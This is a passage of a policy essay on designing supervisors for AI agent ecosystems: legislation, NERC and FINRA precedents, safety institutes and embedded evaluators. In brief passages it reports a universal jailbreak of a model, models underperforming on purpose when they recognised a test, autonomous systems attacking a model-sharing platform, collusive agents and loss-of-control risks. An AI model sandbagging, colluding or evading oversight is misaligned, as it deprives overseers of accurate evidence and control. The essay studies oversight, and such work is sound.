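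Senator Bernie Sanders wants a cabinet-level agency. Its head would report directly to the president rather than through a commerce secretary who is also responsible for trade and industry. Higher rank would bring more attention and probably more money, but it would not settle which companies the agency covers.

### One developer and one model at a time

These proposals would help with one route to joint failure, in which many companies build agents on the same flawed model. A good evaluator at the developer might find the flaw before it reaches them all. The other routes depend on how agents interact after release, often at companies that never trained a model.

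A purchasing platform that rents a model is not a frontier developer under FRONTIER's July definition, so it would have no obligations to the new office, however many hospitals relied on it. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted in June that the bill's predecessor left most companies that deploy AI outside its direct scope. The new office would therefore have no authority over the platforms and no record of who depends on them.

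SAFE's evaluators would see a great deal inside each developer, but they would not see how one developer's agents react to another's unless somebody pooled their findings and added data from the platforms. The liability rule is more relevant, since it covers an agent that harms a stranger's business. But it applies only after the harm, and somebody has to trace the harm to one model's unintended action. In a price spiral among shopping agents, there may be no such action, because every agent may have done what its user intended.

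A licence under MONITOR comes before release, when there is no population of agents to observe. Judging by the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, a licence based on tests of one agent looks like a poor guide to how a team will behave. Schiff (2026) warned of "rogue collusive AI agents" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, three months before he introduced the bill. His regulator would need tests with groups of agents, and a way to reopen a licence when agents in use behave differently than they did in tests.

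Another gap in Anthropic's draft is that it would let the government block a model only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or evasion of its developer's controls. The government could not block a model over an honest misreading of order confirmations, even if the damage passed the draft's $1 billion threshold.

Congress could fix much of this by amending any of the bills. An amendment could extend the bill to agent platforms and widely shared services above a certain size, require them to record which models and services they depend on, and let their customers report incidents too. The new office would then need people who study markets and networks as well as people who test models.

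### Sharing authority with sectoral regulators

Such an agency would work alongside the regulators of the hospitals, banks and shops where agents act. Existing law offers several ways to divide the work.

One option is to name a lead authority for each company. The EU does this for technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on, such as large cloud companies. The EU's financial authorities classify some of these suppliers as critical, and one authority acts as lead overseer for each, with the right to demand documents and inspect premises. This would suit agent platforms well, because a platform with customers in nine sectors might otherwise have to answer the same questions nine times, and no authority would have a complete view of it.

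A duty to consult leaves the decision with the agency but makes it hear from other regulators and departments first. The health department, for instance, may know that hospitals restock overnight and that an update at 2 a.m. is a bad idea. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has a duty of this kind. It must consult the bank regulators before it proposes a rule, and if one of them objects in writing, it must describe the objection and its response when it adopts the rule. Consultation takes weeks, which is acceptable for a standing rule on how platforms test their updates.

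Other regulators could also have a veto over the agency's rules. FSOC can set aside a bureau rule by a two-thirds vote if it would endanger the banking system or financial stability. A similar veto would protect patients from an agency that understood software better than medicine. If each regulator could veto rules alone, however, the agency would be as slow as a council. A high voting threshold would reduce that risk, and the veto should not apply to orders issued during an incident.

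With backup power, by contrast, the sectoral regulator goes first and the agency steps in if it fails to act. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, can ask another bank regulator to take enforcement action. If that regulator neither acts nor offers an acceptable plan within 60 days, and the bank's condition or conduct is dangerous, the FDIC may act itself. In an emergency, it need not wait the full 60 days. This arrangement would suit a bank that runs agents on its own systems, where the bank supervisor already has authority, but the time limit would have to be cut from 60 days to hours.

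The best division would probably have the agency lead on platforms and shared services and sectoral regulators lead on the firms that use agents, with the agency holding backup power where one firm's agents threaten others.

### Overlap, capture and the wait for a law

Critics expect a new agency to duplicate the work of existing ones. A hospital with a runaway agent might have to report it to the health department, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the new body, and two of them might give the hospital opposite instructions. A single reporting form and a lead authority would remove most of this duplication and conflict. Some tolerable overlap would remain, because a large bank can both use agents and operate a platform for its business customers.

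Capture is harder to answer, because the agency would oversee a small number of rich companies, hire from them and lose staff to them. Putting it in the Commerce Department adds to the risk, since that department's job is to promote American business. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and gave the safety regulation to a new commission. Placing government evaluators inside companies may not prevent capture either. In 2009, David Beim, a Columbia professor who reviewed the New York Fed's supervision at its request, found its staff too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Private verifiers have the same weakness if the companies choose and pay them. The July FRONTIER Act would have GAO, Congress's auditor, check their independence every year, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. An agency responsible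 for the whole ecosystem has a small advantage, because it would face lobbying from hospitals, banks and retailers that suffer from a platform's failures, as well as from the AI industry.

Passing a law and putting it into effect also takes time. Obernolte and Trahan turned a discussion draft into a bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July bill as pending in committee, and any bill not enacted by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the July text does little to set up the office that would implement it, and a law can pass quickly but leave nobody ready to carry it out. If Congress passed SAFE in mid-2027, most of its measures would begin around the end of 2028.

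To shorten the wait for a statutory body, the Bank of England set up an interim Financial Policy Committee in February 2011, two years before the statute took effect. The interim committee had no binding powers, but it published assessments and made recommendations that its successor could build on. The United States could do the same with a small unit in the Commerce Department that maps dependencies and takes voluntary reports from platforms. The unit would have to rely on goodwill, and companies that fear what the map would show have little reason to help.

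### The scenario under an agency

An agency built on the current bills would be little help on the morning of the faulty update. It might have evaluators at the company that trained the model, but the model would be working as it did the day before. The purchasing platform did not train a frontier model, so it would not have to report to the agency, which would learn of the problem from the health department or the news.

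Suppose instead that the law covers platforms. The agency knows which hospitals, banks and shops use this one and has the number of an engineer at the company who can answer questions. By mid-morning, three hospitals and a bank have named the same platform in their complaints. The agency asks the company what it changed overnight, and its own engineers give a test copy of the agent a few order confirmations and see it place the same order twice. Before noon, the agency tells the company to restore the previous version and to hold the orders placed since the update until someone has checked them. Because the agency also supervises the suppliers' platforms, it can tell their operators that the surge in demand is false.

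The agency still needs the sectoral regulators. A blanket hold on orders would stop the correct ones too, and the agency's engineers don't know which hospital has two days of insulin left. The health department can find out and tell the agency which orders to release first. Bank supervisors can do the same for cash. If the agency acted an hour sooner by not consulting them, the hold could do more harm than the update.

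The agency's order has no legal force in Europe. The company may well restore the old version everywhere, since it runs the same software for all its customers. European hospitals would then benefit from a decision their own authorities had no part in. If the company ran a separate version for Europe, those hospitals would have to wait for someone else to act.

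## An industry-funded standards body under a government regulator

An agency supervising AI agents would need engineers who know how platforms work, and most of those engineers already work for AI companies. A self-regulatory organisation can use their expertise while they stay in those jobs. The industry funds the organisation and supplies the experts who draft its rules, while a government regulator approves the rules and can overturn the organisation's penalties.

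The main argument for this arrangement is that the people who run a platform know things outsiders don't, such as which kinds of update go wrong, how fast they can restore an earlier version, and which proposed rules would only produce paperwork. Industry fees can also pay for staff whom a government salary would not attract. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks funding should "likely mostly come from industry" for this reason, and to cover the computing power that large tests require, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Companies have a motive to cooperate, since one platform's disaster could bring distrust and harsh new laws on all of them. The public regulator has the final say, so the industry can't simply write itself lenient rules.

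### How the power grid got binding standards

The closest precedent is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Utilities founded it in 1968, three years after a large blackout, and its standards were voluntary for almost four decades.

On 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines owned by FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, sagged into trees and switched off within 40 minutes. None was carrying more than its rated load. The utility's alarm software had failed about an hour earlier without the operators knowing. The power shifted to other lines, which overloaded and switched off too. Shortly after 4 p.m. the failure spread across eight states and Ontario in less than ten minutes and cut off about 50 million people.

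A US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had violated several NERC standards, but NERC had no power to fine it for them. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory. NERC had been asking Congress for this since the late 1990s, and Congress agreed in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005.

Under the act, NERC writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or returns them. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, but it can't write one itself. A team of industry engineers drafts each standard, and companies comment on the draft. To pass, the draft needs two-thirds of a vote that NERC weights by industry segment so that the large utilities can't pass it alone. NERC's independent trustees then adopt the standard and send it to FERC. Six regional entities audit companies and propose fines, which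 can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. A fine takes effect no sooner than 31 days after NERC files it with FERC, which can decide in that time to review the case.

Control centres called reliability coordinators each monitor a wide area of the grid in real time. NERC and FERC do not run the grid themselves, but NERC's standards oblige utilities to follow the coordinators' orders, even an order to cut off customers. An operator who can see the current state of the network therefore makes the decision in an emergency.

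### From trees to fines

The rule on trees went through this system fairly quickly. In February 2006, NERC's board adopted a standard that made utilities keep set distances between vegetation and major lines. FERC approved it in March 2007, along with 82 others, and it became mandatory that June. A year later, NERC sent FERC its first batch of penalties. Only two included a fine, both under the tree standard: $180,000 for Baltimore Gas and Electric and $75,000 for MidAmerican Energy. FERC let them stand in July 2008, almost five years after the blackout.

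Trees now rarely grow into major power lines, and North America has not had another cascading blackout on the scale of the one in 2003. Mandatory standards probably explain part of this, but utilities had good reason to trim their trees after 2003 anyway, and grid operators also acquired better monitoring equipment.

Large failures still happen. In September 2011, the loss of a single power line in Arizona cut off 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico within about 11 minutes. The regional entity that audited western utilities also ran the reliability coordinator that should have seen the danger, and it later accepted a $16 million penalty. Separate organisations now do the two jobs.

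### Twelve years for a rule on cold weather

Other standards took much longer. In February 2011, a cold spell froze power plants in Texas and forced the grid operator to cut off customers in rotation. That August, FERC and NERC staff recommended that plants prepare for winter, and NERC followed with a voluntary guideline. It began work on a mandatory standard only after another cold spell in January 2018.

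That work was still under way when a much worse storm hit Texas in February 2021. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. The grid came within five minutes of a complete collapse. FERC and NERC staff later found that 81 percent of the generating failures caused by freezing had happened at temperatures above the plant's stated design limit. Many owners evidently did not know, or had not tested, what their equipment could withstand.

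The first mandatory cold-weather requirements took effect in April 2023, twelve years after the first incident. A stricter standard for generators followed in October 2024. FERC had twice told NERC to tighten an exemption that plant owners could claim for themselves, which suggests that the industry's drafters were lenient and that the public regulator noticed. When severe cold returned in January 2025, grid operators did not have to cut off anyone's power, although the weather was less extreme than in 2021.

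Two other cases are a closer parallel to AI agents because many machines shared the faulty software settings. In August 2016, a wildfire in California briefly disturbed the grid. Inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, misread the disturbance, and about 1,200 megawatts of solar power shut off. NERC issued alerts, but FERC did not approve a binding standard on the problem until July 2025.

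In July 2024, a faulty line in northern Virginia caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many data centres were set to switch to backup power after three dips in a minute, so about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid at once. The settings protected each data centre, but their combined effect was to leave the grid with far too much power. Nobody lost electricity, and NERC published a review within six months. In September 2025 it sent recommendations to utilities, because its standards did not yet bind data centre companies. A similar body for agents would be quick to investigate an incident but slow to write a rule, and slower still if the cause lay with a company outside its membership.

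### The brokerage model

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the example that AI companies prefer. It took its present form in 2007, but its legal basis is a 1938 law. Nearly every American brokerage that deals with the public must join. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists its main tasks as writing and enforcing rules, licensing brokers, settling disputes and monitoring each day's trading for manipulation and insider dealing.

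FINRA's monitoring is its most relevant function for an agent ecosystem. Firms must report their orders in a common format, so FINRA can compare orders from many firms and exchanges and detect schemes in which no single firm's trades look suspicious.

The SEC has more control over FINRA than FERC has over NERC. It approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties, and can delete or rewrite a rule itself. Even so, the SEC and FINRA both missed Bernard Madoff's fraud for years. FINRA and its predecessor had examined his firm repeatedly, and Madoff had once served on the predecessor's board. Inside knowledge of the industry didn't help examiners catch him, and his standing in it may have made them less suspicious.

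### From Hassabis's plan to a body without a regulator

Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July 2026. Developers would share new frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release, and it would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of release in the United States. The plan also covers foreign models and open ones, whose weights anyone can download, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*. If the tests found a major risk, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

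The industry did not fully agree on the form. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wanted a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a model's release.

The administration was working on something similar to Hassabis's plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan would have given Wall Street and the AI industry a larger role in setting safety standards. It left open who would pay, what the tests would cover and what exactly the SEC would do. The SEC would also have been an odd choice to oversee a body concerned with agents in hospitals,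 since the SEC's expertise is in securities.

Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes. The draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. An order could hardly have made membership compulsory without Congress, so the body would probably have started with voluntary members.

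By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to go ahead without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they hoped to launch their body by early 2027. It would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were undecided. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in October, Vinh Nguyen predicted that Jay Clayton, who chaired the White House task force and had overseen FINRA while at the SEC, would implicitly allow the companies to proceed.

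Without a public regulator, an industry-funded standards body is close to NERC before 2005. Members can agree on good standards, but a company that ignores them faces no fine. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, similarly argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Smaller developers also worry about collusion. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The charge has some merit, because rivals who jointly decide what is safe to sell can keep others out, and they may break competition law if no public authority supervises them.

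### Who writes the standard

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) gave the most detailed critique of Hassabis's plan in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. They consider a FINRA-style body reasonable but doubt that a majority of public members on its board would keep it independent, since those members can acquire conflicts of interest too. They would therefore have people paid with no industry money define what "safe" and "tested" mean, companies pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a public-interest record run the tests. Companies would also have to promise money and access to their models together for several years, so that neither could quietly lapse.

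A body that tests every frontier model before release would have a greater problem with secrecy than FINRA or NERC, because it would learn things that foreign spies want. Nguyen and colleagues recommend setting rules for classified findings before there are any. They also warn against certifying a model on one set of tests, because models change quickly, and would rather certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring. That advice suits agents particularly well, since an agent's behaviour also depends on the tools it uses and the other agents it interacts with after release.

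Their plan is still mostly about developers. In his October article, Nguyen proposes adding a second class of members, including banks and health companies that deploy frontier AI, and letting them appeal to a government overseer if the developers reject their advice. A body with such members would hear about failures that occur in use, but it would need the agent platforms as full members to act on those failures.

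In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) rejects the FINRA model for a different reason. He points out that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. An industry body under the SEC or a Treasury official would ultimately depend on someone the president can dismiss. He proposes that an independent board set a written standard for AI companies and that auditors check that each company has followed it.

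His model is the body that sets international accounting standards. Professional bodies set it up as a committee in London in 1973 and ran it themselves for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board became independent of the firms that funded it, with full-time members who had given up their old affiliations. Since 2009, a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards it writes. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

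Gadinis argues that AI companies already have much of what an auditor would check, including safety frameworks and internal reviews. At Microsoft, one such review has handled more than 1,900 sensitive cases since 2019. His proposal could start without a new regulator and might outlast a change of president. However, confirming that a company followed its procedures reveals little about how its agents behave among other companies' agents. Standardized disclosure, as in accounting, could help with that problem. If every platform had to list in a standard form the models, tool servers and payment services it relies on, the lists could be combined to find services on which too many platforms depend. A supervisor would still have to do this, because the standard-setter wouldn't.

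### A grid without a map

The comparison with electricity is strongest on shared risk. One utility's failure to trim trees caused blackouts in cities that were not at fault, and one poorly run agent platform could likewise disrupt companies that never chose to use it. A company that bears only part of the damage it causes will spend too little on prevention, so voluntary standards tend to fail in both industries.

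Agent supervisors could also borrow a safety rule from the grid, which operators must run so that the loss of any one line or power plant doesn't start a cascade of failures. A standard for agents could require that hospitals in a region can keep ordering medicines if any one platform or model stops working, and a supervisor could test this in an exercise before anything fails. The grid's statutory goal, essentially to avoid cascading failures, is also close to the goal an ecosystem-level supervisor would have.

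The differences are mostly practical:

- **The network.** Engineers know where every major power line runs and can calculate what happens if one fails. Links between agents appear whenever a user connects a new tool, often by accident.
- **Entry.** Nobody can build a power station unnoticed. A small team can launch an agent platform in days, from any country, so a membership list would soon be out of date.
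- **Measurement.** A grid's frequency shows at a glance whether supply matches demand. No comparable number exists for agents. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, see significant ambiguity even about what standards for advanced AI should cover, when, and who should set them.
- **Speed.** The tree standard took nearly five years to produce a fine, but trees grew no faster in the meantime. Companies replace their AI models within months.

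Slow standards could still work if they covered lasting practices, such as releasing updates in stages or keeping the previous version ready to restore. Rules about particular models or kinds of attack would often be obsolete before they took effect. The body would also need something like a reliability coordinator, which the agent ecosystem lacks.

### How much power a private body may hold

American courts let private bodies assist a regulator but not govern in its place. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme because the industry's boards only proposed prices and a federal commission made the final decision on them.

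Recent cases have depended on whether the regulator can change a private body's rules. In November 2022, a federal appeals court held that Congress had given too much power to a private horse-racing authority, because the FTC could approve or reject its rules but not modify them. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. In 2024, the same court accepted the authority's rule-making power but not its enforcement power, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider. A law for AI agents would be legally safer if it let the regulator rewrite rules, as the SEC can, rather than only return them, as FERC does.

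In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business at once. The ruling was preliminary and did not cover ordinary fines. But a platform that a private body ordered offline in an emergency could make much the same argument. The simplest solution is for the private body to investigate and recommend a shutdown, and for an on-call government official to sign the order.

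### The scenario under a standards body

Hassabis's body would test new models, not updates to a platform that rents one, so it would not have caught the fault.

Suppose instead that Congress created a body like NERC for agent platforms. One of its standards requires platforms to try each update on a small share of customers first and to stop automatically if orders repeat. If the company has complied, a few hospitals receive extra gloves, the company withdraws the update, and most customers never hear of it. The industry's knowledge is most useful here, because engineers who have seen a bad update know what to look for in the first hour.

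If the company has ignored the standard, the body can do less. Its staff know whom to call at other members, and can ask them to stop their selling agents from treating the duplicate orders as real demand. Those members may well agree quickly, because their staff understand the problem. The body can also advise the company to restore the old version. If the company refuses, an official at the public regulator has to sign an order. If the law provides for no such order, the hospitals must wait or disconnect. The company would probably not be fined until the following year.

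European hospitals would benefit too if the company staged its releases everywhere, but the American body could not require that.

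## Turning AI safety and security institutes into supervisors

An AI institute, a government body that tests advanced models, employs its own engineers, while an industry-funded body borrows them from the companies it oversees. A legislature could turn an institute into a supervisor by giving it more powers, without the hiring that a new agency would need.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the strongest candidate for supervisor. With advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, it builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that models try to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest of these networks without human help. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which requires skill and a developer's trust.

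Engineers who can simulate a company network could probably simulate a few dozen hospitals and suppliers, let agents trade among them, and install a bad update to see what spreads. The sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues suggests that such group tests would catch failures that tests of single agents miss. The institutes would still have to learn how a hospital restocks and how a bank records cash, which sectoral regulators already know.

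### Research bodies without legal powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been a research body, not a regulator, since the government founded it in November 2023. It says its purpose is to inform governments so they can keep the public safe. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and told Parliament that it deals with serious AI risks with security implications, not with bias or free speech. AISI began in the science and technology department and is now part of the Cabinet Office. In November 2024 Kyle said the government would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence. The bill he expected in 2025 did not appear that year.

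AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary to attract them. Some roles require security vetting.

The American institute has had less money and less stability than the British one. The British government committed £100 million to the team that became AISI, while Congress allowed its American counterpart up to $10 million in its first full year. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), the change moved the institute's remit towards standards and innovation and concentrated its evaluations on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks. Those categories don't cover errors such as a purchasing agent misreading an order confirmation. In April 2026 the department was about to appoint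 Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director, but it reportedly changed its mind and chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. The institute has since become CAISSI, but the bills that would give it powers over developers have not passed.

### Testing by consent, supervising by right

AISI also tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release that April. Within six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The fix may have worked, but the public had only OpenAI's claim to rely on, and the company was free to release the model either way.

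A US bank supervisor would have four things that AISI lacked:

- Compelled access: examiners may inspect any of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath.
- Binding findings: the supervisor can turn a criticism into an order that the bank must obey.
- Sanctions: it can fine the bank and remove its executives.
- Appeal: the bank can contest an order at a hearing and then in court.

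Proposals to strengthen the institutes tend to leave out an appeal process. An institute hardly needs one when testing is voluntary, because a company that disagrees with a result can ignore it. But an institute that could stop a release might cost a company billions because of a faulty test. It would have to publish its reasons and let someone who had not run the test review them quickly.

### Would enforcement end candour?

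Developers currently show testers things that a statute might not compel them to share. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving assessors early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and the models' raw reasoning. The reasoning helped assessors spot models that did badly on purpose when they recognised a test. A law can require a company to hand over a specific document, but it cannot easily require an engineer to mention an odd result nobody has asked about. If the testers could fine the company, its lawyers would want to approve every answer.

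Aviation offers some support for the worry that enforcement discourages candour. In 1975 the FAA asked pilots to report their own mistakes and promised not to use the reports against them, but pilots were wary of telling an agency that could suspend their licences. The next year NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports. Separating reporting from enforcement largely solved the problem without abolishing the FAA's penalties.

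One objection to voluntary access is that the company can withdraw it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) raises this objection to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Public employees can have such ties too, but a statute can impose conflict-of-interest rules on them, and the company cannot remove them.

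*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) complicates both positions. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks developers' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence now, so that the industry can develop standards that someone later enforces on everyone. If she is right, an institute with power to punish would at first have few clear rules to apply, but it would need access straight away to gather the evidence.

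### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have begun what amounts to a trial of voluntary access, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators therefore needed to work inside the company.

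Anthropic announced in October that it had given METR staff "employee-like access", and likened them to resident bank examiners. The company's stated reason, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would send assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

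| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Examiners at a US bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, by agreement | Selected models and records for six weeks; OpenAI decides on further requests | Any of the bank's affairs, by law |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Transluce publishes, but nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions | Examination reports stay confidential |
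| Power to compel changes | None | None | Formal orders and fines |
| Disagreements | Anthropic cannot veto a report | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee of its foundation | A hearing, then the courts |

The evaluators resemble bank examiners more in where they work than in what powers they have. But METR, unlike an examiner, can publish its conclusions. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. A later review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

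These reviews suggest that a voluntary evaluator will sometimes criticise the developer it assesses, but they don't show that anyone else could check its judgement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this and give its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic alone decided how to respond to them.

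OpenAI's pilot suggests that a company may give evaluators less access than it promised. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access, but by November Transluce said its own access was "not comparable" to that. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company, within an agreed scope. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor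 can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Even so, OpenAI has expanded voluntary access at a pace it chose, and the terms for testers have improved. The sample contracts it published in 2025 required testers to get its written approval before publishing anything. Apart from the rule on employee conversations, Apollo's terms let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

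None of this shows whether developers would stay candid with an evaluator that could punish them, because none of these evaluators can. Banks have long shared information with supervisors who can punish them, and those supervisors have often been reluctant to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not forced the bank to fix its problems quickly enough. The case for giving an institute a legal right of access is therefore stronger than the case for letting it impose fines. Since these evaluators all work at developers, a supervisor of the agent ecosystem would need the same right at agent platforms, where no comparable programme exists.

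### An early-warning system that begins with volunteers

Pranav Mehta proposes a macroprudential early-warning system that would let an institute monitor risks across companies before it has any new powers. The system would cover the models that developers use internally for research, testing and production. Developers' own evaluators, hired testers, independent researchers and government testers would report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches, or alignment failures such as hidden backdoors.

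The reports would go to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, while CAISI would handle technical evaluation and standards. The coordinator would rank each report by severity and send it to one of four working groups, which would cover cyber threats, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft and sabotage of models. Each group would agree in advance on emergency measures, such as isolating a network or revoking access. The worst cases would go on to the National Security Council.

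The coordinator would also compare reports from different developers. If the same kind of jailbreak worked at two of them within one reporting period, the coordinator would suspect a shared weakness. This part of the plan is properly macroprudential, since neither developer could see the pattern alone. Comparing reports would also suit agent platforms, because Mehta wants to track shared model designs, cloud providers and outside tools.

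Mehta would start with a voluntary pilot, which is possible under existing authority to convene companies and set standards. The pilot would give legislators a tested reporting format to build a law on, and would depend less on one president's executive order. He acknowledges that neither BIS nor CAISI has a mandate to require companies to report AI incidents or to enforce such reporting, and he calls their roles in his plan a hypothesis to check with those involved. He also concedes that the host agency is currently disinclined to enforce, and that the plan could create false assurance.

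He also worries that a later government could misuse the system, for example to coerce developers or punish those out of favour. He would limit by law what officials may do with the reports, keep model weights and user data out of them, and make the scheme expire unless legislators renew it. These safeguards would also make companies more willing to volunteer. But the plan assumes that major developers comply, and it leaves released products for a later phase. A platform that rents its model would not be in the pilot.

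### Advice from one body, orders from another

An institute could limit itself to investigation and leave enforcement to another body, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses after a crash, but it cannot fine an airline or write a rule. It makes recommendations, and the transportation secretary must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department.

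For AI agents, the law could give the institute a right to enter platforms and obtain their software, and require a regulator to act on the institute's findings or explain why not. Companies could report their own mistakes to the institute under a rule like the FAA's, with no penalty unless they had acted deliberately. Some of what they disclosed would still reach the regulator, which would need enough detail to justify an order. But companies would have more reason to share information with the institute than if it could also fine them.

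Separating the institute from the regulator slows action. The transportation board urged railways to adopt automatic train control after a collision in 1969, and the railways finished installing a modern system in December 2020. A regulator without its own engineers might also copy the institute's advice or delay while it looked for a second opinion. For agent platforms, a legislature would first have to choose the regulator.

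### The faulty update, with an institute on call

Under present law, the American institute would have no early role when the purchasing platform installs its update. The platform isn't one of the developers the institute has agreements with, and the fault poses no cyber, biological or chemical threat. If the health department asked for help, the institute's engineers could soon confirm with the model's developer that the underlying model had not changed. To find the fault, they would need the platform's own software, and the platform company could take a day to decide whether to share it.

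With a right of access, the engineers get the old and new versions within the hour and run them side by side on the same order confirmations. They can also test the fix, which the other proposed supervisors would find difficult. If thousands of purchasing agents cancel their duplicate orders at once, the suppliers' selling agents may treat it as a collapse in demand and cancel production or deliveries. A quick simulation might show that cancelling in batches is safer. The institute then advises the regulator, which signs the order.

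The simulation could also be wrong, because the institute has to guess how the suppliers' agents will react unless their platforms share data too. One hospital still has no insulin on order, so the regulator cannot wait long for a better model. It would have to release the urgent orders by hand while the engineers kept testing.

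## The EU AI Office as a supervisor of systemic risk

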